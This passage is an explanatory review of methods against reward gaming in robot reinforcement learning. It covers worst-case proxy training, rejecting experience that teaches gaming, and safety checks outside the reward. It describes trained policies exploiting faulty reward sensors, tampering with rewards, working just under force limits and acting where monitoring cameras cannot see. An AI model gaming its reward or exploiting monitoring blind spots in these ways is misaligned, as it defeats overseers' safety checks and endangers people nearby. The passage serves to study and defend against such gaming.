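Liu and colleagues don't try to correct the proxy. They consider every reward function that has a chosen correlation $r$ with the proxy under the reference policy, and train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. If the true reward is one of these functions, the policy's improvement over the reference policy is at least

$$r\bar{R} - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - \bar{R}^2}$$

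Here $\bar R$ is the policy's average gain on the proxy, in standard deviations, and χ² measures how differently the two policies divide their time between situations. χ² is zero if they behave identically and infinite if the new policy enters a situation that the reference policy never enters.

Suppose the correlation is 0.9 and the proxy improves by one standard deviation. If χ² is 2, the true reward improves by at least 0.46 standard deviations. If χ² is 10, the lower bound falls to −0.41, so the policy may be worse than the reference despite the high correlation. Training on this formula therefore favours gains that require little change in behaviour.

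Liu and colleagues tested the method on the four problems that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used and on training a language model, with five runs for each problem. It achieved better worst-case scores than an earlier method that also discourages departures from a reference policy, and its scores on the true reward were competitive. The assumed correlation ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin. Because the real correlation is unknown in practice, they tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case score.

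How well the method works depends on its reference policy. This training would discourage a robot from taking a fast new path close to people, but also from taking a safer path that the operators had never used. Liu and colleagues excluded runs from the worst-case score when the policy entered situations that the reference never visited, so the score leaves out an important kind of risk. They reported the time spent in those situations separately. Those runs would need the closest inspection when a robot works near people.

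### Rejecting experience that teaches gaming

Opryshko and colleagues try to stop gaming while the policy is learning it. Their software first trains a reward model on experience that contains no gaming. Later, when the robot receives a reward that differs noticeably from the model's prediction, the software copies the learning system twice and trains one copy with the new experience and the other without it, typically for 5,000 updates in the grid worlds. The current reward model then scores both policies. If the copy trained with the new experience scores lower, the software discards that experience and resets the environment.

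Three of the seven test tasks involved simulated robots with false sources of reward:

- A four-legged robot received a bonus of ten times its contact force when that force exceeded 400 and its speed exceeded 3.5, in the simulator's units. This represented hard footfalls overloading a motion sensor.
- A running robot gained extra points when its front end dropped low at a speed above 6, as if a sensor too close to the ground were overestimating its speed.
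- An arm gained 50 points for holding its tip in a small region for 15 steps, which represented pressing a button that tampered with the reward.

Policies trained with ordinary learning exploited the faults. Across all seven tasks, with ten training runs each, the new method performed about as well as training on the true reward. Training on the three robot tasks took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long. A simpler method, which froze the reward model after the initial training, also matched true-reward training in five of the seven tasks. In Absent Supervisor, though, it led to gaming, while the full method did not.

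The method cannot reject gaming that the reward model already rewards. If the initial experience included points for touching a palm, the software could accept more touching as progress. Without initial experience, the method did no better than ordinary learning. Its guarantee also weakens quickly as the reward model becomes less accurate. With the default discount of 0.95 and test runs of 30 steps, an error of 0.1 points per step limits the guarantee to experience that would lower the true return by more than about 3 points.

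The method might even reject a valid penalty. Suppose the initial experience contains no collisions, so the reward model has not learned that they are penalised. The robot then hits someone and receives a large penalty. The copy that learns from the collision takes a slower, safer route, but the old reward model scores that route lower because it accounts only for the delay. The method would then reject the penalty. Opryshko and colleagues did not test such a case. A physical robot would also have hit the person before the method could reject anything.

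### Checks outside the reward

A simpler precaution is to measure safety in ways that do not affect training. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends logging real task metrics separately from the reward, and gives the example of a robot that learns to trigger a sensor without completing its task. For a handover robot, a team could train on wrist force and separately record the closest distance between the person and any part of the arm. If the reward rises while that distance shrinks, the policy may be gaming the safety term. The separate measure misses any hazard that nobody thought to record. It also becomes less independent if the team repeatedly uses it to choose between policies, because this favours policies that happen to do well on it.

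A second sensor helps most when it fails for different reasons from the first. Suppose each of two cameras misses a hand 10% of the time. If their failures are unrelated, both miss it 1% of the time. If a box on the table hides the hand from both cameras in 5% of cases, both miss it at least 5% of the time. Training can make these shared misses more common if the safety term is based on the same two cameras, because the robot is not penalized for acting where neither can see.

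Audits of near misses can reveal a policy that stays just under a threshold. If the limit is 50 newtons, the team can compare the share of contacts between 40 and 50 newtons before and after training. A larger share after training suggests that the policy has learned to work close to the limit, even if recorded violations stay at zero. Contacts that the sensors miss won't appear in a list of near misses, so reviewers should also watch a random sample of runs in which the sensors detected no contact, though such a sample is unlikely to include very rare events.

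Hard limits outside the policy are the strongest of these checks because they apply no matter what the robot has learned. They work only if training cannot change them, which was true of the limits in Xiao and colleagues' experiments. Even then, a limit covers only the quantity it measures. A cap on speed does not stop a slow arm from crushing a finger, and a protected zone around a person does not help if the system misjudges where the person is. A policy may also learn to operate right at the limit, so the limit needs a margin. The team should count how often the limit intervenes, because a robot with no recorded injuries may be relying on it hundreds of times a day.
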